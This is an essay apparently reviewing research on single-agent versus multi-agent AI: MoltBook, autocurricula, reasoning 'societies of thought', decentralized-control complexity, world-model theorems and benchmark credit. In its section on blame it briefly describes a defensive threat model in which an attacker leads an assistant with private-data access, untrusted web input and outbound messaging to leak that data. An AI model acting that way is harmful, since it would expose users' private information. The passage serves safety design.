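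In a still simpler test, agents were asked to continue a count by reading the last number and posting the next. Of 50 posts, 35 got no reply. The other 15 got 17 comments, of which six continued the count correctly, ten were off-topic or spam, and one had the wrong format. Even the agents that replied often ignored the thread's topic, so this result fits the idea of pure silence less well than the arithmetic result does. Some accounts could be posting advertisements or stock remarks regardless of what they read.

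The researchers also examined ordinary posts, in case their own had looked suspicious. Popular posts drew more replies, but the replies were mostly shallow and rarely led to an exchange. An agent may have been silent because it never saw a post, or because it saw it and had no reason to answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, though paying agents in a currency they value, or instructing a random sample to read a thread, would help. Li and colleagues had no human comparison, and an exam question from a stranger would probably go unanswered on most human social networks too.

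MoltBook therefore provides only weak evidence about what large groups of agents could do if they had a reason to cooperate, but it is good evidence that putting many capable agents in one place is not enough to make them do so. The model copies that settled on a shared name, by contrast, were in an experiment that paired them and rewarded them for matching.

### How quickly the results age

Anthropic added a feature to its harness that periodically cleared the context window, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as the window filled. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the feature became useless. An external aid can become unnecessary once the person or model using it improves, as with the extra key presses that expert Tetris players abandon. Removing part of a harness shows whether the model being tested needs that part, so the test has to be repeated for the next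 model.

As models improve, the team results may not all change in the same direction. If Kim and colleagues are right that teams help least where single agents already do well, better models should make teams less useful on the same tasks with the same budget. The safety gap between teams and single agents shows no clear trend with capability. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on the news recommender, at 3 points against 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer who measured the gap on only one of these tasks would have been wrong about the other.

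## Should the single agent remain the unit of study?

Researchers have to choose whether to explain and test one agent, a team or a whole population. Hutchins remarked that fields often make this choice by tradition. Critics of the single-agent paradigm argue that interaction produces abilities that a lone learner would never acquire. Defenders reply that a team often amounts to a single agent, and that single models keep getting better at hard problems.

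### Problems that learners create for one another

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a solitaire game on a 19-by-19 grid. The player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible, and the best plan is to line the edge of the board. A player who has found this plan has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places white stones turns the game into Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

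If intelligence is the ability to adapt to many environments, an agent can become only as clever as its environments require. Researchers therefore have to keep building new environments by hand, a bottleneck Leibo and colleagues call "the problem problem". Adding a second learner eases it, because each learner's improvement gives the other a new problem. Leibo and colleagues call this self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. Their best evidence comes from programs that learned backgammon, chess and Go by playing against themselves.

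Cooperation can also create a series of problems. If villagers overgraze a shared pasture, they can appoint watchmen, but then someone has to make sure the watchmen do their job.

An autocurriculum can also lead learners back to earlier strategies. Players of rock-paper-scissors who keep learning to beat each other's latest choice soon return to where they started. A program that forgets how to beat its earlier versions can do the same, so developers usually make it practise against many of them. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans avoid such cycles because their cultures preserve knowledge for so long. They credit achievements such as the Moon landings to communities, not individuals.

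The argument is convincing for games, but it concerns how agents are trained. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, needed opponents to learn. The finished program can be studied alone, as can the capture-the-flag agents whose networks tracked their teammates. A population may therefore be needed to explain how a skill arose but not how it works.

### Why new data might need interaction

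*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about models that learn from existing data. A program that had learned everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. At some point a program has to generate new data. A reinforcement learning agent does this, but in a small, unchanging world it settles into habits and stops seeing anything new. A language model that trains on its own output tends to lose the unusual cases. Other agents keep changing the world as they learn, so they could keep supplying new data.

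Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that in nature this happens through competition, personal relationships and the merging of individuals into larger units. Faster cheetahs select for faster prey, which in turn select for faster cheetahs. Animals that know one another can trade favours, cheat and copy one another. Cells joined to form bodies that regulate them, and human language lets groups coordinate their members without merging them into a single body.

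They admit that current multi-agent algorithms still fail to build new innovations on earlier ones. In two-player contests, the strongest strategies narrow to a small set that beat one another in a cycle. Copying can also leave too little to copy, because too few individuals innovate when innovating takes much effort and imitating takes little.

Their own example shows that new data doesn't always have to come from other agents. The surprise in the double-slit experiment came from light, so a lone experimenter in a rich enough world could keep finding new things. A solitary mathematician can use a proof checker to test whether a proof works, and there will always be more theorems to prove. Their argument is strongest for a learner confined to a small, fixed world.

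### Intelligence as a social property

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect advanced AI to be a society of agents and people, not one giant mind. They think earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, created new social units rather than upgrading individual brains. In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent" than he was.

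Evans and colleagues want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents. A court works because its roles, such as judge and attorney, are well defined whoever fills them. They offer MoltBook as an early glimpse of an agent society, though hardly any agents there answered the questions researchers posted.

The grain system did something no scribe could do, so it had collective intelligence in one sense. But it did only that, whereas the scribe could also cook, argue and learn a new trade. A widely used definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, and by that standard the scribe was more intelligent.

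Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the definition of intelligence assumes an agent with a clear boundary, a given environment and fixed goals. It therefore leaves out how boundaries form, and cases where two agents' goals take shape as they interact. The criticism is fair, but their alternative, which treats intelligence as a process, would be hard to test because they say it "can never be spoken of clearly".

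### Conversations inside one model

Evans and colleagues also cite a study that two of them co-wrote, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). It compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer, with ordinary models of the same families on 8,262 problems. Another language model marked each text for signs of dialogue. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask itself questions and answer them. It also shifted perspective and reconciled conflicting views more often.

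To test whether dialogue helps, Kim and colleagues found a feature inside a smaller model that is active in expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They then had the model work on 1,024 number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. In another experiment, they rewarded a small model only for correct answers in the right format, and it began to question and contradict itself.

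The evidence that conversation itself helps is weaker. Randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than random non-conversational ones, so most of the gain came from something particular to the surprise feature. Strengthening that feature also made the model check its results more often, which a person can do without imagining a debate. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits account for a little over a fifth of the gain, and the cause of the rest has not been established.

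Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a text that one model writes in several "voices" is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind simulating a discussion. The voices use the same weights and can read everything the others wrote, so none has private information. Nor can an experimenter replace one with a stranger, as cross-play does with agents. This fits a single agent that organises its reasoning like a group. Research on human teams may help to explain why that organisation works, which favours critics of the single agent as the unit of study. But Kim and colleagues discovered the organisation by examining individual models, so their study does not show that the single agent is the wrong unit.

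### Rewriting a team as one agent

Suppose ten warehouse robots can each move in four directions or stay still, and that they share everything they see. One controller with the same information could choose for all of them, from

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

joint actions. An eleventh robot would raise the number to 48,828,125. But the controller doesn't have to search the whole list. It can choose each robot's move in turn, taking the earlier choices into account. It can also copy any plan the ten robots could follow, so the best controller does at least as well as the best team.

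*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar argument for language models. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single model has read, and M the messages that a team would pass on after reading the same material. The messages are computed from C, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information. The single model could write the same messages to itself and then decide as the team would have done. With ideal use of the information, it can't do worse.

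*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that one model can play every role in a team and produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities. The proof assumes that the roles all run on the same model, the tools behave predictably, and the next step depends only on the visible history. In tests on several kinds of task, one model playing all the roles matched such teams at lower cost, because it did not have to reprocess shared text for each role.

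The proof also assumes that each role reads the same history in both arrangements. It doesn't cover cases where designers hide the author's reasoning from the reviewer but a single model playing both roles would remember it. It also doesn't cover teams built from different companies' models.

Real models don't make ideal use of what they read, and they tend to lose coherence as the context window fills. A teammate's short summary could therefore help a model even though it contains less information than the full text. The proofs establish what an ideal single agent could do, but experiments are needed to show whether a real one does it.

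### When the information is split

Treating a team as one agent fails when no member has all the information. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of three switches are up, and Ana, Ben and Chloe can each see a different switch. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, Ana can only guess whether the lamp is on, even if she and Ben combine what they know, but all three together know for certain. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) uses the same odd-or-even rule to show that discussion can be essential even when the information held by any one or two people is useless by itself.

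In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) worked out how much harder planning becomes when each member of a team acts on its own observations. The table gives the worst-case difficulty of deciding whether a plan can reach a given total reward within a limited number of steps.

| Who acts | What they see | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
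| One agent | Everything relevant | P-complete (solvable in a time that grows as a power of the problem's size) |
| One agent | Only part | PSPACE-complete (probably not solvable that quickly) |
| Three or more agents | Each sees part, but together they see everything | NEXP-complete (certainly not solvable that quickly) |
| Two or more agents | Each sees part, and together they may not see everything | NEXP-complete |

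The clearest contrast is between the first and third rows. If a fixed number of agents could pool their observations, they would have the one-agent problem in the first row. Planning is provably harder when they can't. Planning for such a team is almost certainly harder than planning for one agent with partial information, but this result doesn't prove that.

The proof uses a game with tiles. Two players each learn the position of one square on a board and choose a tile for it without knowing the other's square. They lose if their squares are the same or adjacent and the tiles don't match, or if the corner square has the wrong tile. A player who saw both squares would need only two suitable tiles, but players who can't see each other's squares need to agree in advance on a tile for every square. With 20 random bits per position, the board has 1,048,576 squares, so even a short game can require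 a very large plan.

An agent that acts alone on partial information can summarise its past as an estimate of the current state of its environment. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that such a single estimate is not generally available to a team. Each member also has to allow for what the others may have seen and how they will react.

The problem is easier in some restricted cases. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), it becomes NP-complete if the members' actions and observations don't affect one another. If the members also share a single goal and every step carries the same penalty, it becomes as easy as the ordinary one-agent problem.

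Giving agents different information doesn't guarantee that discussion will help. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave copies of a model different parts of the evidence, their debate did better than a set of separate answers that used less computation, but worse than random guessing among the four options. The agents in the shared food order failed in a related way, by acting before reading their messages.

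### What a general agent must have learned

Müller argued that Brooks's robots contained more representation than his slogan suggested. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) bears on the same dispute. It proves that anyone who knows how a sufficiently general agent responds to different goals can work out a world model, which the paper defines as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead to each result.

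The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, that the agent can always move between. The world's probabilities never change, and the agent always has at least two possible actions. The agent must handle sequences of up to n subgoals, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of a result and P̂ is the estimate worked out from the agent's choices, then

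|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a sticky door opens on half of all attempts, and the agent achieves half the best possible success rate. The estimate is within 0.1 of the truth if the agent can handle 101 subgoals, and within 0.01 if it can handle 10,001.

The estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals. For example, one could let a robot choose between aiming for at most 30 door openings in 100 attempts and aiming for more than 30. A competent robot will pick the likelier outcome, and as the number varies, the point at which its choice switches is a clue to how often the door opens.

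In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to worlds that agents only partly observe and to less general agents.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a rough world model from such an agent's choices. Brooks's robot Allen, which avoided walls and wandered, comes close to this case. The feedforward timing agent had only one task, so the theorem doesn't apply to it either.

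The theorem is a strong reason to look inside general agents, but it does not exclude representations outside them. It concerns lasting knowledge of how the world behaves, which can be in a network's fixed weights, while a record of the current task can still be in a notebook or a trail. The theorem also takes the agent's boundary as given. If the agent is a language model together with its files, some of the world model may be in the files. If a crew behaved like a general agent, the theorem would apply to the crew, even if no member had the whole model.

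Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could also make social explanations of human intelligence unnecessary. An animal that would die if it navigated wrongly the first time would need a world model even if it had no social life. This shows that social life is not the only possible route to a world model, but not which route evolution took or where an artificial agent's tasks should come from.

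### Single models and hard problems

In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers.

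The reported AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best recent evidence for keeping the single agent as the unit of study, because Claude contributed to it without a community of rival AI mathematicians. But the proof was not the work of one model alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude had also learned mathematics from a community's writing, and the checkers verified a proof too long for any reader to verify.

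OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from many agents, and Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, have since announced a stronger one. These results make it harder to argue that AI needs a population of competing learners to solve famous problems, though they don't establish whether one agent or many is better.

### Scores, inspection and blame

Whether researchers study one agent or many affects what a benchmark score means. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5 per cent of the time. But a simple vote among five answers given without discussion reached 74.7 per cent, so the debate seemed to help only because the researchers had compared it with one answer.

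Across nine studies, teams beat a single model's one answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared or reversed when the single model could also answer several times. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends crediting teamwork only when the team beats a single-agent method that used at least as much of the resources the researchers chose to match. He counts a vote among five runs as a single-agent method because no run reads another's answer, though one could also call the runs a crowd, like the people who guessed the weight of the ox. A score therefore measures a whole arrangement of model, program, computing budget and partners. In Hanabi, for example, cross-play showed that self-play scores measured pairs rather than individual agents.

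Inspecting a network can reveal what an agent has learned about its teammates, but not what a partner will mean by a signal or what a file will contain tomorrow. Even knowledge that seems to be inside the agent can be hard to locate. Researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to read information from a network's activity. Richens and colleagues warn that this can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or both. Their method avoids the problem by using only the agent's behaviour, but it can't identify which parts of the network matter.

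Errors are also harder to assign in a team, but Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, favour systems built from agents with deliberately limited abilities, partly because investigators can trace a failure to a component by experiment. They also split information and permissions between agents as a safety measure. For example, they would not let one company assistant read private data, read untrusted websites and send messages out, because an attacker could use an assistant that does all three to leak the data. They accept that one agent may still be better for tasks that need unbroken reasoning or a single shared context.

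Tracing an error by replacing components works well when one component is faulty, but can mislead when the fault is in the combination. When Alice and Bob bring different codes to the pet game, replacing either one with someone who uses the other's code fixes the problem. The test therefore leads the investigator to blame whichever one they replaced, although each plays perfectly with a partner who uses the same code. It makes more sense to blame whoever paired them without checking that their codes agreed.

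Credit is just as hard to assign. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited AI in its headline, while Williams's headline about the same collaboration credited a mathematician.

### Testing what a community knows

Psychologists usually test people one at a time. If different people know different facts, researchers can add up what each person knows, as Wegner and colleagues did with couples.

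If a tester asks Ana, Ben and Chloe separately whether the lamp is on, each can only guess, and pooling their guesses doesn't help. The tester could ask each of them about their own switch, but only someone who already knows how the lamp is wired would think of that. The Sumerian grain system presents the same problem on a larger scale. The scribes might know nothing about the economy, and asking them about deliveries would reveal the pieces but not how the system combined them.

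Individual tests also don't measure whether people can find and use what others know. Someone who knows which colleague to ask scores no better on a closed exam than someone who doesn't. Asking people how well they understand something is no substitute, because they mistake other people's knowledge for their own.

A fair test compares a community's answers with the pooled answers of its members tested separately, as in studies of group recall, but lets the community use its usual records and instruments. If the community does better, its knowledge lies partly in how it combines what members know. If it does worse, as agent teams do when they average an expert's view with everyone else's, its members know things that the community can't use. Experimenters can run this test on a crew or a laboratory but hardly on a whole society. Individual tests will therefore remain the main evidence for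 large communities, though they measure what each member knows much better than how the community combines it.

### Disagreements that evidence can settle

An experiment could test whether a learner needs other learners to keep improving. It would give one agent rivals and another a program that keeps generating suitable tasks, with the same computing budget, and then test both on unfamiliar problems. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues should expect the agent with rivals to keep improving after the other stalls. If both improved equally, the case for studying populations as the source of new abilities would be much weaker.

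Researchers could also test whether the voices in a model's reasoning matter by rewriting its dialogues as monologues that keep every check and change of plan, then training one copy of a small model on each version. Kim and colleagues found that models trained on dialogues learned faster than models trained on monologues. But the monologues were written separately, so the two sets may have differed in more than conversational form.

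Other disagreements depend on what an explanation is for. If ten robots share all their information and act on it as one controller would, we predict the same movements whether we call them one agent or ten. A mechanic looking for the robot with the broken wheel needs to treat them as ten, while a programmer writing the controller can treat them as one. Likewise, whether the grain system was more intelligent than the scribe depends on whether intelligence means doing one thing no individual can do or coping with many different situations, and more facts about Sumer would not settle which meaning to use.
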